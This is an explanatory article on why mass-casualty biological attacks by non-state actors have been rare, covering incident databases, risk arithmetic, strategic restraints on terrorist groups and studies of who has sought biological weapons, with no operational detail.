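# Why mass-scale biological attacks have been rare: motives, extremism and the risk of self-destruction

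## How rare are biological attacks on a mass scale?

A biological weapon is a pathogen (a disease-causing microorganism, such as a bacterium or virus) or a toxin made by a living thing, used against people, animals or crops. Governments ran programmes to develop such weapons for much of the twentieth century. Some cults, extremists and private poisoners have also tried to acquire them, but most of those efforts hurt nobody. Few people outside governments have ever attempted a mass-scale attack, meaning one that kills or aims to kill at least a thousand people, and none of their known attempts has killed that many.

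People often confuse biological weapons with chemical ones. In *Toxic Terror*, a collection of case studies, Jonathan Tucker distinguishes them by how they work. Chemical agents are man-made poisons that act within minutes or hours, whereas a pathogen multiplies inside its host and typically takes two days or more to produce symptoms. Sarin, the nerve agent that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is a chemical weapon. Toxins fall between the two. Most databases class them as biological because living things make them, but they neither multiply nor spread from person to person.

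Unlike anthrax, some pathogens are contagious, so an attack can spread beyond the people it first reaches. This affects motive as much as the death toll. Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, writing in 2022 for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argue that nobody who releases a contagious agent can be sure whom it will reach, and that a group using one must accept the risk of killing its own supporters. The risk of self-destruction, in which the disease may infect the attackers or the people they claim to act for, gives a group with a local or national goal a strong reason to avoid contagious agents. A group that wants to destroy the whole existing world might be drawn to them because their spread is hard to control.

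Biological attacks are classified by who carries them out and why. Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, classes an incident as terrorist when a person or organisation conspires to use violence for a political, ideological or religious goal, and as criminal when the aim is extortion, murder or another non-political goal. These two categories are usually called bioterrorism and biocrime, while biological warfare is carried out by states. The boundaries are not always clear. A government can supply a group without directing it, and many perpetrators are never identified, so researchers have to guess the motive from the target. For example, Dolnik and Pate (2002), who worked on the same database as Tucker at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, assumed an ideological motive when a letter of white powder was sent to a parliament, even if nobody knew who had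 sent it.

### Counting the incidents

The usual starting point is the Global Terrorism Database, kept by START, a research consortium led by the University of Maryland. In their Combating Terrorism Center article, Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek report that 38 of its more than 200,000 events from 1970 to 2019 were biological, or about one in five thousand. According to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, an attack must at least have been attempted to be included, and its perpetrators must act intentionally, use or threaten violence, and not be agents of a state. START leaves out plots that failed or that the police broke up beforehand, and threats that nobody acted on.

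Searches of the same database can produce different counts. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched the same database for the same fifty years and found 33 attacks. The difference of five cases is an eighth of the total, though it would be negligible in a study of bombings.

Another START project, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), records chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) incidents. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced it with 517 events from 1990 to 2017, and 107 of the incidents in its 2017 update were biological. That is nearly three times the 38 in the Global Terrorism Database, even though POICN covers a much shorter period. The main reason is that POICN also counts plots and attempts to acquire an agent, while the 38 cases are all attacks that were carried out or attempted.

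POICN continues as an online database. Its newest tally, reported by Binder (2025) in *Foundational Datasets*, lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 22.3%, or about 132, involved a biological agent. Only 28 of these were attacks or attempted attacks, so for each case in which somebody used or tried to use a biological agent, nearly four others stopped earlier. About half of the biological events involved toxins, and since 2011 every biological attack or attempt has. The record for living pathogens is therefore far smaller than these totals suggest, and smaller still for contagious ones.

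A 1994 study by Harvey McGeorge, which Tucker summarises in *Toxic Terror*, found more than 244 chemical and biological incidents in 26 countries since the First World War, and linked only a quarter of them to political motives. Criminals, disgruntled employees, mentally ill people and others were responsible for the rest. McGeorge defined terrorism broadly enough to include any deliberate contamination of food, water or medicines, which brought in many cases arising from private grudges. He also did not separate chemical from biological cases, so his 25% figure is not an estimate of how much biological violence is political. Tucker's own count of biological events alone, from 1960 to early 1999, was much more evenly split, with 66 criminal and 55 terrorist events.

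START's main event database, by contrast, excludes purely criminal acts, which sometimes leads to odd omissions. Binder notes that it leaves out four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012 because the motives were plainly criminal. They belong in a separate prototype database of criminal cases, which has 71 chemical, biological and radiological events, most of them from 2014 to 2023.

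None of these collections covers warfare. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) drew on histories of state programmes and found 18 cases of use or possible use in warfare between 1915 and 2000. They estimated that bioterrorism and biocrime each occur roughly once a year, but warned that other estimates range from about a third of that rate to three and a half times it.

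### Deaths, illnesses and intentions

Whether criminals or terrorists have done more damage with biological agents depends on the measure. In Tucker's records, eight criminal attacks killed 29 people and injured 31. Terrorists killed nobody, but in 1984 one group, the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon, contaminated restaurant food and gave 751 people food poisoning. Because of that one attack, terrorists harmed about twelve times as many people as criminals did.

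The 1984 Oregon outbreak would also account for more than nine-tenths of the injuries in the longer series. Tin and colleagues found 33 biological attacks in the Global Terrorism Database over fifty years, which caused nine deaths and 806 injuries. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used START's specialised database and found far more biological events, 123, but only 59 injuries. The injury count is lower because that database begins in 1990, after the Oregon outbreak.

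The number of people killed or sickened in an attack doesn't show how many the attackers meant to kill. The Oregon cult was trying to keep voters at home during a local election. In 1972 a student group in Chicago called R.I.S.E. planned to kill most of humanity, but abandoned the attempt before harming anyone. Oregon ranks first among the cases by illnesses and R.I.S.E. last, but the order reverses when they are ranked by intended deaths. Intended deaths are a better guide to how many people want mass killing, but they are harder to establish than actual deaths or illnesses, since the evidence is often a confession, a manifesto or an informant's word. Binder also found that some criminal poisoners caused large numbers of casualties without planning to, out of ignorance or indifference.

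The count includes a completed mass-scale attack only if it covers attacks by states. Japan's biological attacks on Chinese towns in the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, according to the records that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, and one of them set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

### Hoaxes, secrets and abandoned plots

Hoaxes greatly inflate the record. The Monterey database held 26 biological incidents for 2000 and 607 for 2001, the year in which someone posted letters containing anthrax to American media offices and politicians. Dolnik and Pate found that 22 of the 26 and 600 of the 607 were hoaxes. That leaves four real incidents in 2000 and seven in 2001, and all seven were the anthrax letters. Many of Tucker's 55 terrorist events were also hoaxes, and he dropped 22 of the 55 from his closer analysis because they lacked too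 much basic information.

Secrecy has the opposite effect, because all of these databases rely on public sources and so omit any incident that the police and press missed or that a government kept quiet. Government announcements can also create an apparent wave of incidents. START's database shows a spike in 1998 because the Chinese authorities announced 22 events by one group that year, and Binder points out that they reported only two others from 1990 to 2024. The United States accounts for about a third of the individual perpetrators recorded, which Binder thinks is most likely because its courts are relatively open.

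A mass-scale attack might have gone unrecognised, because people would notice a thousand deaths but might well take them for a natural epidemic. The plot behind the Oregon outbreak came out only when the cult collapsed and members turned informant. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's possible cases of state use include a regional anthrax epidemic with more than 17,000 human cases, whose origin is still unsettled. We can therefore be nearly certain that no non-state group has carried out a mass-scale attack, but much less sure that few have tried.

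Abandoned plots are the main reason for that weakness. Binder knows of 32 CBRN plots of all types that the plotters gave up, at least 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. Binder adds that many people who carried out ordinary bombings may have first looked into CBRN weapons and dropped the idea, leaving no trace. Plots that the police stopped are evidence that somebody was willing to attack, but nobody can say how many would have come to nothing anyway.

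### Three ways for an attack to be rare

Suppose the record were perfect. It would still not explain why so little has happened. Recent work on risk splits the question into parts with a short formula, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies have set for their models:

Risk = *N* × *P* × *H*

*N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance an attempt succeeds, and *H* is the harm a successful attempt causes. Because these terms are multiplied, a small value for any one of them lowers the total. Each set of invented figures below gives ten expected deaths a year.

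| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone tries | 0.01 | 10% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Many try, almost all fail | 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Many succeed, on a small scale | 2 | 50% | 10 | 10 |

Counting only successful mass-scale attacks would not distinguish the top two rows. Each implies one such attack in a thousand years, and so a 95% chance of seeing none in fifty. But if hardly anyone tries, the success rate can rise at most tenfold before it reaches certainty, while if many try and fail, it can rise a thousandfold, so anything that made success easier would matter far more. Distinguishing the two cases requires counting attempts, and hoaxes, secrecy and abandoned plots make attempts the hardest part of the record to count.

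Multiplying the terms also hides the fact that they depend on one another. A low chance of success can reduce the number of attempts, because people who expect to fail may never start. The plotters who gave up on chemical or biological agents and turned to bombs seem to be an example, although the database rarely records their reasons.

According to Anterola and colleagues, the inputs for estimating the risk of sophisticated biological attacks remain expert guesses that no outcome can test, because the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete success, and the harm is hypothetical. For cyberattacks, researchers can check each input against incident records and correct a bad estimate. "Effectively zero" slightly understates the number of attempts, since Tucker lists ten failed ones by Aum Shinrikyo alone. But even ten failures leave the success rate uncertain.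 Ten independent failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%, and these were not independent, because one organisation made all ten attempts.

### What fifty quiet years can prove

The same arithmetic works for years. Take it that no non-state attacker has killed a thousand people with disease in the past fifty years, and assume that the chance of such an attack is the same every year, with no year affecting the next. Call that chance *p*. The probability of a single quiet year is 1 − *p*, and the probability of fifty in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself fifty times:

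(1 − *p*)^50

As *p* goes up, fifty quiet years become harder to put down to luck. The conventional cut-off is the value of *p* at which so long a run would happen only 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So the record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any yearly rate up to about 6%. Dividing three by the number of years without an event is a quick check that gives nearly the same answer.

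The 5.8% figure is an upper limit on the annual rate, not an estimate, and the true rate could be a hundredth of it. Fifty quiet years have a 61% chance of happening at a rate of 1% a year and a 95% chance at 0.1%, so the record can barely distinguish the two rates. It does rule out the view that an attack of this size was due every few years. But a rate of 5.8% a year, which the record allows, would mean a 45% chance of at least one attack in the next decade. The limit also depends on the length of the quiet period. Thirty quiet years would put it at 9.5%, and a hundred would bring it down to 3%.

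Extrapolating from smaller attacks gives another rough estimate of the rate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a pattern from earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about a third as likely. An attack that kills a thousand people would then be roughly a thirtieth as likely as one that kills a single person. They assume one attack a year, which gives about a 3% chance each year of an attack that kills a thousand or more, and about a one-in-five chance of fifty years without one. The 3% figure is probably too high, since most recorded biological attacks killed nobody. But if harm does follow this pattern, most of the expected deaths come from attacks so rare that a short record will usually contain none.

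These estimates assume a constant rate of attacks, and there are good reasons to doubt that assumption. Attacks come in bursts. Binder traces the peaks in CBRN attacks since 1990 to particular organisations in particular places: Aum Shinrikyo in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. Every attack in the database since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. Most of these attacks were chemical, but the same reasoning applies to biological ones. If the danger depends on whether an organisation with the will, the money and the scientists exists, then fifty years may amount to only a few real trials, and the upper bound should be higher than 6%.

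The rate can also change as the world changes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie divided 18 cases of state use by 85 years to get about a 20% chance of biological warfare in any year. They cut it to 10% because many of the cases were part of great-power wars, and most came before the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and from countries that have since closed their programmes. For non-state attackers, they expect the rate to rise. Their models assume that past rates will continue, so they leave out technology that lets many more people build such weapons, which the two researchers regard as the main source of future risk.

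## Why does mass killing by disease suit few violent groups?

The usual explanation for the small number of attempts is strategic. A violent group wants something beyond the deaths it causes, such as attention, concessions, recruits or territory, and chooses weapons that serve that goal. *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, a 2004 literature review by Bale and Ackerman, distinguishes terrorism from other violence by its audience. An ordinary murder involves only a killer and a victim, whereas terrorism also involves an audience whose behaviour the killer hopes to change, and the victims matter mostly for what they represent to that audience. On this account, killing thousands of people is useful only if it moves the audience in the direction the group wants.

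### Jenkins's claim and its revision

The best-known version of this argument comes from Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Jenkins (1974), in *Terrorism Works -- Sometimes*, called terrorism "a means to an end, and not an end in itself". The end might be publicity for a cause, a ransom or the release of prisoners. Jenkins counted fewer than 500 international incidents in the previous six years, which killed 268 people, including terrorists. Although the toll was fairly small, the perpetrators had made headlines worldwide, and European governments had freed captured terrorists or avoided putting them on trial.

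A year later Jenkins told a meeting at Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (Los Angeles Times, 2008). The subject was nuclear terrorism, but the reasoning applies to any means of mass killing. In *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*, Jenkins (1975) argued that terrorists get their power from spreading fear, and that almost any act linked to the word "nuclear", possibly even a hoax, would spread it. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) added that mass casualties could alienate the population. By 1985 he was also arguing that killing large numbers of people with chemical or biological weapons would not help most terrorist groups (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

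Jenkins never treated this restraint as permanent. His 1974 paper predicted that attacks would become more destructive because the public would get bored with the existing kind. In *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006), he revised his claim, writing that many terrorists now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". The bloodiest attacks had killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s and thousands on 11 September 2001. Long, brutal conflicts had weakened the old limits, the more squeamish members had dropped out, and groups needed higher body counts to make the news. Ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had also replaced political programmes.

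He kept part of the original idea. Some groups still killed fewer people than they could have, and even the most fanatical jihadists argued about whether they could accept Muslim deaths. But he no longer claimed that terrorists in general hold back, only that groups do so when they are afraid of losing their audience.

### What makes disease a poor instrument

Most groups would lose supporters if they used disease to kill on a mass scale. Hoffman (2000), in *New and Continuing Forms of Terrorism*, quotes the historian Walter Laqueur's argument that left-wing terrorists in Europe and Latin America claimed to act for the people and wanted popular support, which weapons of mass destruction would not win them. Bale and Ackerman point out that separatists also hoped for international backing, and would probably have lost much of it by using such weapons. Disease could also kill the people the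 group claims to act for.

It is also hard to think of a demand that mass infection would help to win. A government has a reason to pay hostage-takers because they can release the hostages in return. Jenkins noted in 1975 that terrorists who scattered radioactive material could not stop the harm even after they had got what they wanted. This is even more true of a contagious disease, because it keeps spreading. A group could threaten an attack without carrying it out, but any concession would then come from the threat, and a hoax might work just as well. Hoffman reports that experts before 1995 saw few realistic demands that such a threat could support, and thought terrorists could reach their goals by less extreme means.

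Groups with a homeland have the most to fear from retaliation. Separatists tend to operate in a limited territory where their own people live, and Bale and Ackerman argue that the victims' government could take harsh revenge there. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, Tucker argued in *Reassessing the Threat of Bio-Terrorism*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, that traditional groups keep their violence at a level that puts pressure on decision-makers without provoking massive repression. A scattered network has less to fear because, as Hoffman observes, a government cannot easily strike back at an organisation with no visible headquarters or chain of command.

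Disease also takes days or weeks to show itself, whereas a bomb produces wreckage and pictures for that evening's news. Jenkins wrote in 1975 that terrorists had aimed at immediate, dramatic effects and "a handful of violent deaths", and that lingering illness did not fit the pattern. People may take the outbreak for a natural one, so a group that claims responsibility weeks later has to persuade them that it was to blame. This deters only attackers who want credit, and the Oregon cult did not. Hoffman found that many of the deadliest bombings of the 1990s went unclaimed, so the wish for credit was already a weaker restraint than it had been in the 1970s.

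Members of the group may object. Jenkins lists morality, self-image and the need to hold a group together among the old restraints on mass killing, and Tucker argues that indiscriminate killing could cause dissent, then defections and breaches of security. That is a serious danger for a small clandestine group. Hoffman puts the hard core of Germany's Red Army Faction at no more than 20 to 30 people, any one of whom could have gone to the police. But if members who object leave early, a group that has fought for ten years may contain hardly anyone who would refuse to take part.

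Each of these arguments has different exceptions. The argument about demands doesn't apply to a group that makes none, and the one about credit doesn't apply to a group that would rather stay hidden. Nearly all of the arguments apply to a nationalist movement with a homeland, voters and foreign sympathisers.

### Guns, bombs and trucks

The last and simplest reason, which applies to groups with very different aims, is that ordinary weapons already work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Byman and Subrahmanian report that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. They describe most terrorist groups as conservative organisations that are short of money and under constant pressure. A new weapon that fails wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the group, and testing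 it gives the police more chances to find out. So groups mostly use cheap, reliable methods, and any new technology they adopt is usually already on sale and widely used.

Older data show a similar pattern. Hoffman found that fewer than 100 of the more than 9,000 incidents in RAND's chronology of international terrorism from 1968 to about 2000 showed any sign of a plot or attempt to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

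Death tolls help to explain the preference for simpler weapons. A gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida, in 2016. Attackers using vehicles killed eight people in Manhattan in 2017 and 14 in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. The anthrax letters killed five, although the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, one of the US government's leading biological weapons researchers. Aum Shinrikyo, which had scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, killed 13 with sarin on the Tokyo subway.

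This comparison is slightly biased against unconventional weapons, because Orlando was the deadliest of many terrorist attacks in the United States since 2001, while the anthrax letters are almost the only case of their kind. The letters were also not clearly an attempt at mass killing. Even so, anyone choosing between the methods would see this record, and it gives somebody who wants to kill ten or fifty people no reason to use disease.

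Bale and Ackerman argue that a group satisfied with dozens or hundreds of deaths will probably find explosives easier and less risky, and that only a group seeking to kill hundreds of thousands would almost certainly need something else. Hoffman counted little more than a dozen terrorist incidents in the twentieth century that killed more than 100 people. Jenkins, looking at an earlier version of that list in 1985, concluded that killing large numbers was either very hard or very rarely tried. The list doesn't establish which explanation is right, but terrorists seldom killed on that scale with any weapon, so mass-scale biological attacks are rare partly because mass killing by terrorists is rare in general.

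Bale and Ackerman also make the best case that terrorists have a strategic reason to use biological weapons. They think the strongest motive for using an unconventional weapon would be its effect on the audience, because people deeply fear contamination and infection. In their view, a chemical, biological or radiological attack that killed a couple of dozen people would probably be more frightening than a conventional one that killed hundreds. If they are right, this motive gives terrorists a reason to use biological weapons on a small scale, or to pretend to, but no reason to infect thousands, since they can cause the fear without mass deaths. That would fit the hundreds of white-powder hoaxes in 2001 quite well.

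In 1990 the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka, used chlorine, a chemical weapon, against an army camp, but they later abandoned it. Hoffman, who visited the site and interviewed officers and captured fighters, offers several explanations for why they stopped. They were short of imported arms in 1990 but not later. The camp was isolated, so the chlorine posed little risk to civilians, but it would have endangered them at many other targets. The Tigers may also have feared losing the sympathy of Tamils at home and abroad. Finally, the attack failed, as it killed no soldiers and the army drove the Tigers off. All of these explanations may be true, and the case cannot show which mattered most. It does show that needing to keep supporters will not always stop a group from using such a weapon, at least against soldiers.

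### The "new terrorism" of the 1990s

The sarin attack of 1995 shook the older view. Analysts began to describe a "new terrorism" whose practitioners cared less about audiences.

 

In 1977 Laqueur assumed that most existing groups would never use weapons of mass destruction. According to Hoffman, Laqueur wrote in 1996 that most terrorists were still unlikely to use them soon, but that some "almost certainly will". *Catastrophe Update* reports that Hoffman challenged Jenkins's maxim in the 1990s, arguing that religious aims were replacing nationalist and ideological ones and would lead to far more killing.

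Tucker suggests that Islamist extremists, American anti-government militias and apocalyptic cults pursue vague goals that no government could grant. They generally have no political constituency in the country they attack, so nobody there whose opinion they value can moderate them. On this account, a believer who thinks God has ordered the killing may feel less personally responsible for it, and one who expects the Last Judgement may see mass death as a way to hasten it.

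By 2000 Hoffman accepted that the new groups existed but had become more doubtful that they would adopt new weapons. They were still using guns and bombs, and nobody had copied the Tokyo attack, although terrorists had been quick to copy hijackings and political kidnappings. He also noted that terrorists abroad killed 571 Americans in 69 attacks in the 1980s and 87 in 40 attacks in the 1990s, so the average fell from about eight deaths per attack to about two. Within the United States, the number of incidents fell between the two decades, but deaths rose from 26 to 176, and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing caused 95% of the deaths in the 1990s.

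Those figures were a poor guide to the following year. When one attack can cause nearly all of a decade's deaths, the decade's average is weak evidence of how many people the next attacker wants to kill.

The claim about constituencies is the weaker point in the "new terrorism" argument. Tucker says only that these groups lack supporters *in the targeted country*. Al-Qaeda had few in the United States, but it claimed to fight for Muslims everywhere and needed their money and recruits. Byman and Subrahmanian argue similarly that the Islamic State, despite its brutality, has constituents and would not want large numbers of them to fall ill. Religion may remove the restraint on killing outsiders but not the restraint on killing one's own side, which matters a great deal when a weapon might reach both.

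### What 11 September tested

Al-Qaeda's killing of nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 showed that a terrorist organisation would kill thousands on purpose. Tucker concluded that the hijackers would have had few qualms about using unconventional weapons, and noted that Osama bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty. Neither fear of retaliation nor moral revulsion within the group had stopped the attack.

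The audience still mattered, however. Bale and Ackerman think al-Qaeda probably had several aims for the attack, including destroying symbols of American power, damaging the economy and terrifying a vast public by killing large numbers of people. On that reading, al-Qaeda had decided that a very high death toll would serve its strategy, a possibility that Jenkins's original maxim had left out.

Byman and Subrahmanian describe the plot as a combination of two established methods, aircraft hijacking and suicide attack. This supports the argument about familiar weapons and also shows that a group could kill thousands without using disease. But Tucker drew a more worrying lesson from the plotters' years of patient preparation. He thought that an equally systematic effort might eventually succeed with biological weapons.

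After the September 11 attacks, reluctance to commit mass killing could no longer explain why al-Qaeda had not carried out a biological attack. Its leaders wanted biological weapons and tried to get them, so the difficulty of such an attack, or the availability of easier methods, must be a larger part of the explanation.

### The people these arguments miss

The strategic account works best for the groups that committed most of the terrorism of the late twentieth century. It explains why the IRA, the Basque separatists of ETA and the Red Brigades did not attempt mass killing by disease, despite having decades in which to try. It is weaker as a general law because part of it is true by definition. If terrorism means violence intended to influence an audience, then someone who only wants people dead is not a terrorist, and so cannot be a counterexample to the claim that terrorists want an audience.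 Bale and Ackerman accept this consequence and would call such an attack mass murder. They therefore include all violent non-state groups in their study of unconventional weapons, whether or not the groups fit the definition.

The exceptions are mostly people with no supporters to lose. Byman and Subrahmanian see the greater danger in cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death or the end of the world. The FBI now classes some of them as "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society at large and want to cause its collapse. Such people have no demands to make, and familiar weapons are less of a substitute for them because a gunman can't kill most of a country.

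This account generally fits lone attackers badly, even those with limited aims. A person acting alone has no comrades who might defect and no homeland that an enemy could punish. Byman and Margolis (2026), in *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026*, find that the threat within the United States now comes mainly from lone actors and loose networks, often with niche or mixed ideologies. Most still choose guns, knives or cars, which suggests that they avoid biological weapons more because familiar weapons are easier to use than because they worry about how any audience would react. That restraint could weaken if biological weapons became easier to use.

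The strategic reasons also have a selection effect. They deter groups that have something to lose and want only limited harm, so the few that remain disproportionately want to do a great deal of it. The Chicago students of R.I.S.E. were one such group. A low number of attempts (*N* in the risk formula) is therefore no reason to expect the harm from a successful attempt (*H*) to be low.

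## Who has tried to obtain biological weapons?

The people who have sought biological weapons despite these reasons include al-Qaeda's leaders, members of cults, far-right extremists and many people with private grudges. Few of them carried out an attack.

Writers often use "pursuit" for everything from a line in a manifesto to a working laboratory, so it helps to separate four stages. Interest is talking or reading about biological weapons. Pursuit begins when somebody takes a practical step towards a weapon. Possession means holding an agent that could hurt people, and use means attacking with it or trying to.

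| Stage | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Interest | Nobody can count it |
| Pursuit | 245 identified people from 1932 to 2024; about 132 events from 1990 to 2024, including the attacks below |
| Possession | No reliable total |
| Use | 28 attacks or attempts from 1990 to 2024, all with toxins since 2011 |
| A thousand or more deaths | None known |

The 245 people come from a companion database in which Binder and colleagues list 541 criminals and terrorists who sought or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Slightly over half of the 245 wanted toxins, so fewer than 123 people in more than ninety years sought only living pathogens.

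Interest in biological weapons usually becomes known only when police intervene. *Unconventional Weapons of Terror*, an article from the University of Maryland's College of Behavioral & Social Sciences, describes a Maryland man arrested in 2019 and accused of planning an attack that might have involved biological agents. Possession is also hard to establish, because a raid may turn up notes and equipment but no biological agent, and a group that claims to have a weapon may be bluffing.

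Many plotters may still have hoped for mass casualties. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, reported a belief that many of the CBRN cases then in START's database were attempted attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction (WMD). But Binder finds that the plotters generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills.

### Comparing them with other extremists

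A list of people who sought biological weapons can't show what set them apart, because they may simply resemble other extremists. Researchers therefore compare them with extremists who used other weapons, usually by logistic regression:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that a person or group pursues such a weapon, *a* is a constant, each *x* is a characteristic such as age or ideology, and each *b* measures that characteristic's influence while the others stay the same. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power *b* gives the characteristic's odds ratio. Even a strong predictor is nearly useless for picking out individuals when so few people seek these weapons. If one extremist in a thousand would normally seek a biological weapon, and a characteristic has an odds ratio of 3, only about three in a thousand extremists with that characteristic would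 seek one.

McCann (2021), in *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism*, built a new database to test whether Islamic actors are more or less likely than others to pursue CBRN weapons. In a follow-up on biological weapons alone, McCann merged START's specialised records with other databases to compare groups and individuals who pursued biological weapons between 1990 and 2016 with others who had not. The type of actor and its ideology were the most important predictors of pursuit. Pursuit was less likely in ethnically diverse countries, and measures of governance were negatively but inconsistently associated with it.

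The result for type of actor is hard to interpret because most of the lone individuals in the merged data are American. The follow-up could not include both North America and lone actors in one model because the two were too closely correlated. If the data include so many Americans because of open courts, part of the apparent effect of acting alone may come from being caught in the United States.

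In *Extremists and Unconventional Weapons*, Guarrieri and Meisel (2019) compared individuals in a START dataset of chemical and biological perpetrators with violent extremists in another START dataset, on radicalisation in the United States. Older extremists were more likely than younger ones to pursue chemical or biological agents, and students and the jobless were more likely than people with jobs. Single-issue extremists, who fight over one matter such as abortion or animal rights, were more likely to pursue these agents than Islamist, far-right or far-left extremists. They found no evidence that gender or education made a difference.

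The age result may reflect how the study selected people. Guarrieri and Meisel counted ordinary members of groups that sought these weapons only if they had helped make the decision to seek them. The comparison dataset is a random sample of extremists without that restriction. Decision-makers are probably older than followers whatever weapon they choose. The study also lacked data on gun ownership, internet use and personal relationships, and had too few cases to examine differences between countries. Guarrieri called the study exploratory in the UMD College of Behavioral & Social Sciences article.

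*Breaking taboos* studied 140 insurgent organisations from 1998 to 2012 and found that those that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. It interprets these attacks as a willingness to break accepted rules for shock value, which would also make a group readier to use a forbidden weapon. That is plausible, but very violent groups may simply be more likely to do both.

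Some of these results also depend on how researchers label ideologies. In related work on CBRN weapons of all types, many earlier findings were no longer supported when researchers counted anti-abortion violence as religious and classified other single-issue terrorism by its wider ideology. Guarrieri and Meisel's ideological result depends on the single-issue category, so the same change could weaken it.

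### How much can so few cases show?

Suppose followers of one ideology carried out seven of the 28 biological attacks since 1990, or a quarter. If the attacks were independent, that ideology's true share could be from about 11% to 45%, at 95% confidence. In practice the uncertainty is greater, because a single group may attack several times.

A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is to have at least ten cases for each characteristic in the model, so 28 attacks would support two or three characteristics, while the 107 biological incidents in START's 2017 data, which include plots, would support about ten. The small number of attacks is probably one reason researchers study pursuit instead of use, and why many of them add chemical cases. But a model built on the larger sample describes pursuit rather than use, and pursuit may include both somebody who looked into poisoning a spouse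 and somebody who wanted to kill a city's population.

The totals can also depend on how a database records a single group. A separatist organisation that carried out almost two dozen chemical attacks in the late 1990s is listed with only one in the Global Terrorism Database. The data can support a broad finding, such as that ideology matters, but are too sparse to rank the rarer ideologies reliably.

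### Seven kinds of motive

Because there are few cases, Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek also draw on expert judgement. In their Combating Terrorism Center article, they sort perpetrators by seven kinds of motive, and treat intent as depending mainly on ideology and capability mainly on organisation. Their ratings, which they call preliminary, describe the situation at the end of 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic.

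Binder's newer totals allow a rough check. They cover all CBRN weapons, and more than three-quarters of the events involved chemicals, so they should not be read as a ranking of interest in biological weapons. The table omits the smaller categories and cases with no known motive.

| Ideology or motive | Events, 1990–2024 | Attacks or attempts among them | Individuals identified, 1932–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
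| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 168 |
| Ethno-nationalist | 126 | 56 | 18 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 46 |
| Criminal | 43 | 12 | 178 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 23 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 56 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Animal rights and environmental | 13 | 10 | 2 |

Ackerman and his co-authors judge that Islamist extremists have the highest overall motivation for bioterrorism, and Islamists account for a third of all the CBRN events. Guarrieri and Meisel found that Islamists are less likely than single-issue extremists to pursue chemical or biological agents. Both results can hold, because the table shows how many of the people who sought CBRN weapons were Islamists, while the regression estimates how likely an Islamist was to seek chemical or biological ones. A very large movement can account for the most cases even if hardly any of its members are interested in such weapons.

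According to the article, apocalyptic cults probably have the greatest interest in the most advanced biological weapons. Few such groups exist, and even fewer have any real ability. The evidence comes largely from Aum Shinrikyo, so the judgement is more about that one group than about apocalyptic cults in general.

Ethno-nationalists, who fight for a people or a homeland, show moderate interest, mostly in simpler weapons. The event totals, including the 126 for ethno-nationalists, count chemical weapons used on battlefields, so they need not conflict with the strategic reasons such groups have for restraint. At least 122 of the 284 CBRN attacks took place during an active insurgency, but Binder reports very little sign of serious biological work by insurgents. Those who were interested mostly just explored the idea. The article rates the far left's interest as lower overall.

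Accelerationists, who want to hasten the collapse of society, are the article's main concern on the far right. The table shows a wide gap between interest and action here, with 56 identified people but only two attacks or attempts in 22 events. The totals don't show how often the police intervened or the plotters gave up. Anti-abortion extremists show the reverse pattern, with 22 attacks but only two identified people, so their rank depends on whether one counts events or perpetrators.

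The article describes animal-rights and environmental extremists as somewhat more interested in certain weapons, but bases this on theoretical work, not on recorded incidents. R.I.S.E., the Chicago group, had environmental aims, but a single plot from 1972 is weak evidence about environmentalists today.

Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek expected the pandemic to attract some groups that want to transform the whole world to biological weapons, and to discourage most others. They also warned that any effect might take decades to appear. Binder's data, which run to mid-2024, show no early surge. The last year with more than ten CBRN events of any kind was 2017.

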